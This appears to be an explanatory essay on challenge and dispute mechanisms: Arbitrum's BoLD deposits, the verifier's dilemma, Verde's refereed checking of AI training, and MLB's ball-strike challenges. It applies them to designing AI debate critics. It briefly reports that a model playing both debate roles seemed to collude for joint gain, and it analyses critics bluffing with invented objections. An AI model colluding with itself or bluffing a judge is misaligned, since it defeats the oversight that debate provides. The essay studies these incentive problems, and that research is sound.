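Deposits of this size exclude most people, much as tribunal fees did. Arbitrum therefore lets people pool their money. They don't have to trust each other, because anyone can recalculate the result before contributing. But for Arbitrum Nova, a smaller system holding about $46 million, the *BoLD FAQ* recommends keeping a list of approved participants instead. A deposit of 3,600 ETH would equal about a fifth of Nova's holdings, and a smaller one would make delays too cheap.

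### Attackers who lose on purpose

An attacker can delay a result by making challenges it intends to lose. *BoLD* (Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues, 2024) describes such an attack on Arbitrum's previous protocol, in which each participant could fight only one dispute at a time. One of the attacker's accounts posts a false result. The others back the correct result, challenge the false one in turn, and lose as slowly as they can. With ten accounts, an attacker could delay the outcome by about 20 weeks. Arbitrum therefore admitted only a small group of well-known participants.

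BoLD attaches deposits to results instead of to people. An account that backs the correct result and then stops responding does no harm, because anyone else can continue the defence. All disputes run at the same time, so extra challenges cost the attacker more without prolonging the delay.

The winners receive only 1% of the forfeited deposits, and the rest goes to a treasury that Arbitrum's token holders control. If the winner took everything, an attacker could post a false result from one account, defeat it from another and recover the money after delaying everyone's withdrawals. A debate designer who rewards one player with what the other loses should check whether the two can both gain by working together. Yang, Wang and colleagues' model seemed to do this when it played both roles.

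### The verifier's dilemma

Large deposits make cheating rare. But if nobody cheats, checking earns nothing, so people stop checking and cheating becomes profitable again. This is called the verifier's dilemma. A forum post, *Great post from Ed Felten on why verifiers are hard*, summarizes the problem: "If cops are paid per crime solved, there will be no police."

Mamageishvili and Felten (2023), in *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators*, model one person who posts results and one who may check them. Checking costs *C*. A cheat who is caught loses a deposit *R* to the checker. If nobody catches the cheat, the cheat gains *U* and the checker loses *L*. Neither player can settle on one choice, because a predictable checker deters all cheating and then has no reason to check. In equilibrium, each player mixes its choices so that the other gains nothing by switching:

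- the share of results that are false is *C*/(*R* + *L*), and
- the share of results that get checked is *U*/(*R* + *U*).

A larger deposit therefore leads to less checking. Suppose checking costs $1, a successful cheat gains $1 billion and the checker would lose $100,000:

| | Deposit of $1 million | Deposit of $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Results that are false | 1 in 1.1 million | 1 in 100 million |
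| Results that go unchecked | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 11 |
| Results that are false and go unchecked | 1 in 1.1 billion | 1 in 1.1 billion |

The hundredfold increase in the deposit makes cheating much rarer but doesn't make the system safer. Adding checkers makes the system less safe, because each one relies on the others to check. With a $1 million deposit and 12 checkers instead of one, each checks only 44% of the time. The chance that at least one checks stays the same, but false results become almost six times as common.

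The model assumes that everyone cares only about money. Mamageishvili and Felten expect real systems to be safer, because some people check claims on principle or to protect their reputation. Landis (2023) concludes in *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* that the incentives in these systems don't match the behaviour their designers expect. BoLD mostly relies on people with money in the system to protect it.

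One solution is to test whether checkers are doing the work. In Mamageishvili and Felten's scheme, checkers occasionally have to post a reply before the result is published. Only a checker that has calculated the result can tell when a reply is due, and one that gets this wrong loses its deposit. If checking costs $1 and the deposit is $100,000, requiring a reply for slightly more than one result in 100,000 makes checking cheaper than guessing. Checkers would still need to be paid enough to take part. *Looking for Attention* (2025) develops a similar test, and Arbitrum has suggested adding one to a future version of BoLD.

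A debate critic could face the same dilemma late in training, when most answers are right and searching for errors seldom earns a reward. Mamageishvili and Felten note that a designer could keep people checking by deliberately posting false results. In debate, this would mean planting wrong answers. If searching lowers the critic's reward by 0.05, perhaps through a deduction for long reasoning, and a successful objection adds 1, then searching would be worthwhile only if more than 5% of answers had errors that the critic could find. The designer knows where the planted errors are, so they can reward the critic for finding them without relying on a weak judge.

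### Refereed checking of AI computations

The same method can settle disputes over whether someone ran an AI model correctly. A company that pays others to train a model can't easily tell whether they did all the work. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, a system from the company Gensyn, have the customer give the same job to two or more providers. If the results differ, a referee with little computing power resolves the dispute in two phases:

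1. The providers send short fingerprints of the model at various points in training. The referee finds the first interval where these differ, and the providers rerun that part with more frequent fingerprints until they reach a single training step.
2. The referee compares the operations within that step, such as matrix multiplications, and finds the first one with different outputs. It then recalculates that operation.

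The referee needs about a hundredth of the computing power required to run the model. A provider that saves 20 fingerprints at each level has to repeat less than 6% of the training. The referee accepts the correct result unless all the providers cheat.

Exact agreement is difficult because computers round numbers as they add them, so different graphics cards can get slightly different totals by adding the same numbers in a different order. Under a strict rule, an honest provider could then lose a dispute because of its hardware. Arun and colleagues wrote software that fixes the order. This makes training a model with a billion parameters take 67% longer on one card and 374% longer on another. The whole scheme still takes less than ten times as much computation as running the program once, compared with at least 10,000 times for a cryptographic proof. Verde has no deposits yet, but its designers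 suggest BoLD as a model for them.

Verde can show that a provider ran the agreed program, but not that the trained model's answers are true. In a debate, it could confirm that a critique came from the agreed critic, but a person or another model would still have to decide whether the critique was sound.

### Two challenges for each baseball team

In 2026, Major League Baseball began letting players challenge an umpire's ruling on whether a pitch was a ball or a strike. Cameras measure where the ball crossed the plate, and a computer compares this with a zone based on the batter's height. Only the batter, pitcher or catcher can challenge. Each team starts with two challenges and keeps any that succeed. According to Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis*, a team that has run out receives one more for each extra inning.

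Over the season, the system overturned 54% of the challenged calls, as Blum (2026) reports in *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut*. Baseball Reference's count from about mid-June shows who was most accurate:

| Who challenged | Challenges | Overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Catchers | 2,296 | 59.4% |
| Batters | 2,064 | 47.4% |
| Pitchers | 92 | 34.8% |

Catchers have the best view of the pitch, which probably explains much of their lead. Pitchers rarely challenge, perhaps because teams have noticed how often pitchers are wrong.

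Teams seem to hold challenges back. CBS Sports' *How the ABS experiment has worked so far in the majors* reports that in the first three weeks, players challenged 2.6% of ball and strike calls, or about four per game. With a 54% success rate, fewer than two challenges failed per game, although the two teams were allowed four failures between them. Some challenges may go unused because a game has few bad calls. But players also miss opportunities. Baseball Savant, the league's statistics site, tracks calls that they could have overturned but didn't challenge. New York Yankees staff and players review these misses every day, according to Fox Sports' *The Tigers, led by catcher Dillon Dingler, have been baseball's best*.

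The same article describes a Washington player who tried to challenge a call after his team had used up its two challenges. If he was right, the limit prevented a sound objection.

Blum says the key skill is learning when to challenge. Baseball Savant estimates that Cincinnati gained 16.8 runs from challenges over the season, while Cleveland lost 13.4. Associated Press' *Hitters are winning more challenges in postseason, teams are challenging more overall* (2026) reports that teams challenged more often in the playoffs and batters succeeded more often. If teams had only become less cautious, batters would probably have succeeded less often. Batters may have become better at spotting bad calls, or playoff teams may have been better at it all along.

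### An allowance as a changing price

A baseball team that fails a challenge loses a chance to challenge later. This loss works like the fine *F* in the earlier calculations, except that its size changes during the game. In a simple model, a team has a series of opportunities to challenge. Each success is worth 1, and the chance of success at each opportunity is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. The table shows the minimum chance of success at which the team should challenge.

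| Opportunities still to come | Cost of failing with two challenges left | Chance needed | Cost of failing with one left | Chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.12 | 53% | 2.42 | 71% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 37% | 1.56 | 61% |
| 1 | 0 | Any | 0.50 | 33% |
| None | 0 | Any | 0 | Any |

A team's last challenge is its most valuable, but at the end of the game the team loses nothing by making even a hopeless challenge. Important calls justify more risk. With one challenge left and five ordinary opportunities to come, a team should challenge an ordinary call if it has at least a 61% chance of success, but needs only a 24% chance for a call worth five times as much.

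In American football, a coach who loses a challenge also loses a timeout, one of the team's few chances to stop the clock. Timeouts tend to be most valuable near the end of a close game, so the penalty for a failed challenge can grow at the stage when baseball's penalty falls to zero.

An allowance of challenges adjusts to the situation without anyone having to calculate a fine. But if a debate critic gets a new allowance for each answer, it has no reason to save its challenges when the answer is correct, so the allowance limits the number of false objections without discouraging them. If the judge upholds 30% of invented objections, for example, a critic that may fail twice has a 51% chance of getting at least one upheld, compared with 30% for a critic with only one attempt.

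An allowance that covers many answers, such as two failed objections in every 20 answers, would give the critic an incentive to save its objections for the answers it rates most likely to be wrong. But it could still use any leftover allowance to bluff on the last few answers. A designer might prevent this by ending each batch at a random point, so that the critic can't predict which answer will be the last.

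### When no exact check exists

In BoLD, if both sides deposit equal amounts, a winning challenger earns at most about 1% of what it would lose by failing, so it needs about a 99% chance of winning to break even. This is acceptable when the check is exact, especially for people who also have their own money to protect. But on those terms, if a debate judge wrongly rejected even one sound objection in 50, every objection would lose more than it gained on average. Taking the whole deposit is therefore unsuitable for debates about unclear questions.

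The evidence is less clear in baseball's older video reviews, which cover other kinds of call. According to the Associated Press article *Half of MLB video review challenges led to overturned calls*, teams made 1,261 challenges in one season, and officials overturned 633 calls, or 50.2%. They confirmed 240 calls and let the other 388 stand because the video was inconclusive. More than three in five unsuccessful challenges therefore failed for lack of proof, and some of those teams were probably right.

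Elasky and colleagues recommend that a debate judge also be able to rule that neither side has supported its case. The designer could then penalize only the objections that the judge finds refuted, which would protect critics that point to a possible flaw but can't demonstrate it. But critics might learn to make vague objections that nobody can refute, so even an unproved objection should probably carry a small penalty.

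For the halving procedure to find the error, both sides must also be able to state every intermediate result, and each result must have one correct value. An argument about whether a policy is wise has no such sequence of results, and two honest people could disagree at several points. Random tests of whether someone has done the work likewise require an answer that every honest checker would reproduce exactly.

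A limit on the number of challenges can work without an exact way to check objections. It saves the judge's time even if the judge often errs, but those errors also use up an honest critic's allowance. If critics lose the right to object after two failed challenges and the judge upholds 80% of sound objections, a critic that raises only sound ones will lose that right after ten objections on average, however many flaws remain.
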